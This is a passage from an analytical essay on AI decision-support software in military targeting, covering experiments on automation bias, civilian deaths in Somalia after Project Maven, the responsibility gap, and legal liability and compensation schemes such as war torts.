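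Investigators should not treat a person's or a model's account of its own reasoning as conclusive evidence of what caused a decision. Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes compared the crew's recollections with the tapes, and investigators can likewise compare a model's stated reasoning with its logs and with reruns. Stated reasons can also serve as justifications, even when they don't describe what caused the decision. Under the law of war, a commander's decision must be reasonable given the information she had, so her reasons matter even if she really acted on a gut feeling. Readers can also check a chatbot's justification. If it cites an intercept to support the claim that a ship is carrying nuclear components, an officer can open the intercept and see whether it mentions them.

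## Human reliance on AI and responsibility when the cause is unclear

An officer who checks a chatbot's claim against the original intercept can stop a false report before anyone acts on it. Whether he checks depends partly on him and partly on his working conditions. An investigator has to separate the two before deciding whether the officer was at fault.

### How a person becomes a link in the chain

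If a strike needs a commander's approval, her approval is always a but-for cause of the strike, even if she ignored the software. To find out how the software affected her, an investigator has to ask whether she would have approved the strike without the software's recommendation.

How closely operators check an AI system's output depends first on what the screen shows. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect operators to check less when a system merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation. A commander who sees only "military, 0.92" can accept or reject it, but one who sees the evidence behind it, such as a three-year-old database label, a picture of trucks and a radio intercept, can question each piece.

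She also needs time to doubt them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Some of the other 1,980 would have handled the evidence behind a target and might have noticed a problem, though many were not there to catch mistakes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. One person reviewing those 50 in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each.

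If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, that reviewer will see about one error a day among 49 sound recommendations, and she will learn to trust it. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation's accuracy is constant than when it varies. Improving the software can therefore prevent fewer mistakes than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, so mistakes get through in 2 per cent of cases. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 2 per cent but reviewers then catch only 20 per cent of the errors, mistakes still get through in 1.6 per cent of cases.

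Disagreeing with the software also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In a headquarters, approval might take one click, while a refusal might require a written reason and a call to a superior who wants the target hit. An investigator should compare the procedures for approving and refusing before describing an approval as careless.

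### Experiments on military reliance

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject sound advice because it comes from a machine.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice from the algorithm were an estimated 61 per cent lower than the public's, with a margin of error from 19 to 81 per cent. At that estimate, if 30 per cent of the public followed such advice, about 14 per cent of cadets would.

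Military education may explain the difference, but nationality may too, since the public sample was international and the cadets attend an American academy. The cadets also answered a 12-minute survey in peacetime. All participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which itself reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An officer who starts from a ranked list has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment may understate how often she would follow a wrong recommendation.

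Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

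The result counts against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But an officer's willingness to approve recommendations is different from the ability to spot wrong ones. An officer who distrusts everything the software recommends will also reject good recommendations. An explanation that makes the officer more willing to approve a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is right.

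An AI model's explanations can make people's judgments worse when the model is wrong. In the civilian experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated material with different kinds of help from an AI model. When the model was mistaken, those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict had about 54 per cent lower odds of a correct rating than people with no help. Those who saw only the verdict also did worse, but by a margin that chance could explain. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the intercept behind a conclusion makes the conclusion easier to check, but paragraphs of fluent reasoning may only make it more persuasive.

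Other studies are divided on automation bias. Among those reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, so studies of paid online participants probably overstate the problem for trained analysts. But the experiments did not put trained analysts under the pressure of having hundreds more targets to review. Over-reliance at Minab is therefore plausible, but the experiments do not establish that it happened.

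It can also be hard to tell which bias was involved. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Fogarty's tapes suggest that crew members misread or misremembered the data rather than distrusted the system.

An investigator could test comparable officers to find out how much the software influenced a particular commander. Suppose 50 see the original screen and 50 see it without the software's score. If 45 approve the strike with the score and 20 without it, the score raises approvals from 40 to 90 per cent. Provided the score never leads an officer to reject a strike they would otherwise approve, about 25 of the 45 who approved after seeing it, or 56 per cent, would not have approved without it. That would be moderate evidence that the score changed the commander's decision. The test would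 also help in judging her conduct, because an error that 45 of 50 trained officers would make is a poor basis for punishing one of them.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven's arrival

Real harm is harder to study than people's decisions about invented targets in experiments, because governments rarely disclose which strikes involved AI. According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. An analysis by Shabibi, published by Airwars and The Intercept on 18 November 2026, therefore compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after that date. The main figures are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

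| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row may be due to chance. It corresponds to about nine harmful strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, and a change that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

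Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, so the software could have contributed to the rise in strikes without misidentifying anyone. Several other changes could also have contributed. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that US Africa Command could now attack anyone it deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabab, even if the person did not threaten the United States. It adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. More junior commanders could approve strikes, and the armed forces used more contractors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), the command's officials attributed the rise to Somali forces, which they said had become more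 capable and were helping to develop more targets.

The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from Maven's. A separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

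The death counts are uncertain too. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that American forces confirmed or for which Airwars considered the reporting fair. The two minimums in Shabibi's analysis total 104 for just four years. Unless Airwars has revised its assessments, his figures must include some more weakly supported allegations. American forces had confirmed only five deaths.

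One strike in the second period shows why the total cannot explain a particular death. On 1 April 2018, a drone strike on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes task force members watching live video of people getting into the truck and mistaking the woman and child for an adult man. Some members were inexperienced, and the strike took place under the looser rules. The deaths happened after Maven's arrival, but this timing is not evidence that Maven contributed to them.

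Even proof that Maven increased civilian deaths would not show which deaths it caused. If Maven caused all 54 additional deaths, the average chance that it caused any one of the 79 would be 68 per cent. If it caused only the higher toll per strike, the chance would be 24 per cent. To use either figure in a claim for one victim, a lawyer would first have to rule out the new rules as the explanation, then ask whether AI played any part in that strike. Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, is well supported. Palantir's spokesperson, who called Maven critical to protecting civilians, would need the same missing records to show that it protected them.

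### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, in an article about machines that go on learning while in use. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Adapted to software that recommends targets, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
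2. A trained model can produce a harmful output that its designers and users could neither foresee nor control.
3. The model cannot deserve blame itself. Sparrow's reason is that nobody can punish a machine.
4. When such an output leads to a death, therefore, nobody may deserve blame for it.

Sparrow added that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for civilian deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Just Security describes how the gap might look in practice. The operator did not know about the system's hidden assumptions, the designers have legal protection or never saw the problem in testing, and the leaders who chose the system are unlikely to face a court martial.

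The second premise is the weakest. A commander may know that the software mislabels some buildings even if he cannot foresee that it will mislabel this clinic. Someone who fires into a wood where people often walk is to blame if he hits someone, even though he could not foresee whom. If tests had shown an error rate of 41 in 100 for buildings that had recently changed use, a commander who knew this and skipped the check took a risk knowingly. If nobody ran the tests, the blame may belong to whoever approved the system without them. Designers are in a similar position, since they choose the threshold and decide whether the screen shows the age of a database entry.

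Decision-support software also leaves approval of the strike to a person, unlike the autonomous weapons Sparrow discusses. But that person can be held responsible for the strike only if she had a real opportunity to refuse it. A commander who had two minutes to decide, no access to the sources and no warning had little more control than someone who switches on an autonomous weapon.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' plan would designate an accountable officer for each engagement. Either approach would provide someone who must answer for a failure, but would not by itself make that person blameworthy.

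A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and the software still made a mistake that testing was unlikely to reveal. The same gap exists without AI, since soldiers with binoculars have also made honest and reasonable mistakes. AI could widen this gap by dividing a decision among so many people that each one's contribution looks reasonable. Even then, a state whose forces fired a missile by mistake can owe an explanation and a payment.

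### The moral crumple zone

Institutions may also blame someone too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

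One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators believed that a relief valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. But the light going out meant only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve, which was stuck open. An investigator who starts with what the operators did will find mistakes and see the misleading light as background.

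An investigator can avoid treating the operator as a crumple zone, someone blamed for failures he had little control over, by asking what he could see, how long he had to decide, whether he had authority to refuse, and what happened to others who refused. If the software showed the database label without its date, the analyst who accepted it would have had difficulty catching the error. If it showed a red warning that he dismissed without reading, calling him a crumple zone would excuse his own mistake. An officer designated as accountable would also be a crumple zone unless he had the power to delay a strike and see the sources.

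### Liability without an explanation of the model

Accountability always requires showing, at a minimum, that a state's weapon, and not another force's shell, killed the victim. It is less clear that anyone must also show why the model gave its output, and the main forms of liability differ on this.

| Form of liability | Intent or knowledge | Causation | Possible with the model unexplained? |
|---|---|---|---|
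| Individual criminal liability | Usually intent or knowledge; some courts have accepted recklessness | The accused's part in the attack | Yes, if other evidence shows what the accused knew |
| Command responsibility | The commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | A failure to prevent or punish them; courts disagree on whether it must have contributed to them | Yes, but only if a subordinate committed a crime |
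| State responsibility | Depends on the rule broken; often none | A breach by the state; for reparation, a link from the breach to the harm | Usually |
| War torts (proposed) | None | The state's act in war harmed a civilian | Yes |

A criminal court considers what the accused knew and intended. If messages show that an officer knew a building was a school and ordered the strike anyway, no one needs to examine the software. The model matters more to the defence, because an officer who says he relied on its high score is claiming an honest mistake. The prosecution would then need the record of what he saw, but still not the computation that produced the score.

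Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to stop crimes by people under their command. Software cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who made an honest mistake has not committed one, so the doctrine does not apply in the cases that produce a responsibility gap.

Holding a state responsible does not require finding a guilty individual. Under a rule dating from the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for the acts of members of its armed forces. A claimant who argues that an attacker failed to take feasible steps to verify a target has to prove what the attacker did and could have done. At Minab, the failure to look at available imagery might be enough, regardless of what Maven computed. The main obstacle is finding a court with jurisdiction. Families usually cannot sue a foreign state for acts of war, so their own government has to bring the claim.

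States can also settle without deciding who was right. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The settlement did not require resolving the dispute over why the crew of the USS Vincennes misjudged the plane.

Crootof would make such payments a duty. In 2016 she proposed that states be liable in "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no person acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm from any act in armed conflict, lawful or unlawful. Under this later proposal, a family would have to prove the harm and the state's part in it, but not intent, carelessness or a software defect. No treaty creates such a system, but states have accepted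 something similar for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if no one proves the country was at fault.

Even this limited burden of proof can be too much for victims. US Africa Command confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame in Somalia in November 2025. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command decided that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet its standard, which requires a link between the deaths and its strikes to be more likely than not. A UN-led monitoring network had recorded 12 deaths, but its data covered ground fighting as well as airstrikes. A war-torts court would face the same problem. The flight paths and impact times of the American weapons might help it, though an explanation of a targeting model would not,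 so the court should be able to demand those records from the state.

A claim against the company that supplied the model is the hardest kind to decide without examining the model itself. The claimant would normally have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, which could require the weights, the logs and expert tests. American law also gives military contractors considerable protection, particularly when they built what the government specified.

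### Compensation without diagnosis

If a state can pay compensation without finding out what went wrong, it may pay and change nothing. The sums alone are unlikely to force a change. Paying $100,000 for each of the 157 people Airwars identified at Minab would total $15.7 million, the price of about eight Tomahawk missiles at roughly $2 million each. A government could treat that as an ordinary cost of war and take the next day's targets from the same database. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

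This is a good reason to require an investigation as well, but not to delay payment. A diagnosis may take years or fail, and the family's loss is the same whether the fault lay in a database entry or a neural network. In civil aviation, the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires an airline to compensate the families of passengers killed on an international flight up to a set limit, even if the airline was not at fault. Crash investigators look for the cause separately.

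A war-torts treaty could do the same and set a deadline for the technical inquiry. It could also require every payment record to include the location, the type of error and any AI system involved. After 20 payments involving buildings that had changed use, the records would show a pattern even if nobody had explained any of the outputs. The state could then stop relying on old labels for such buildings while engineers looked for the cause.
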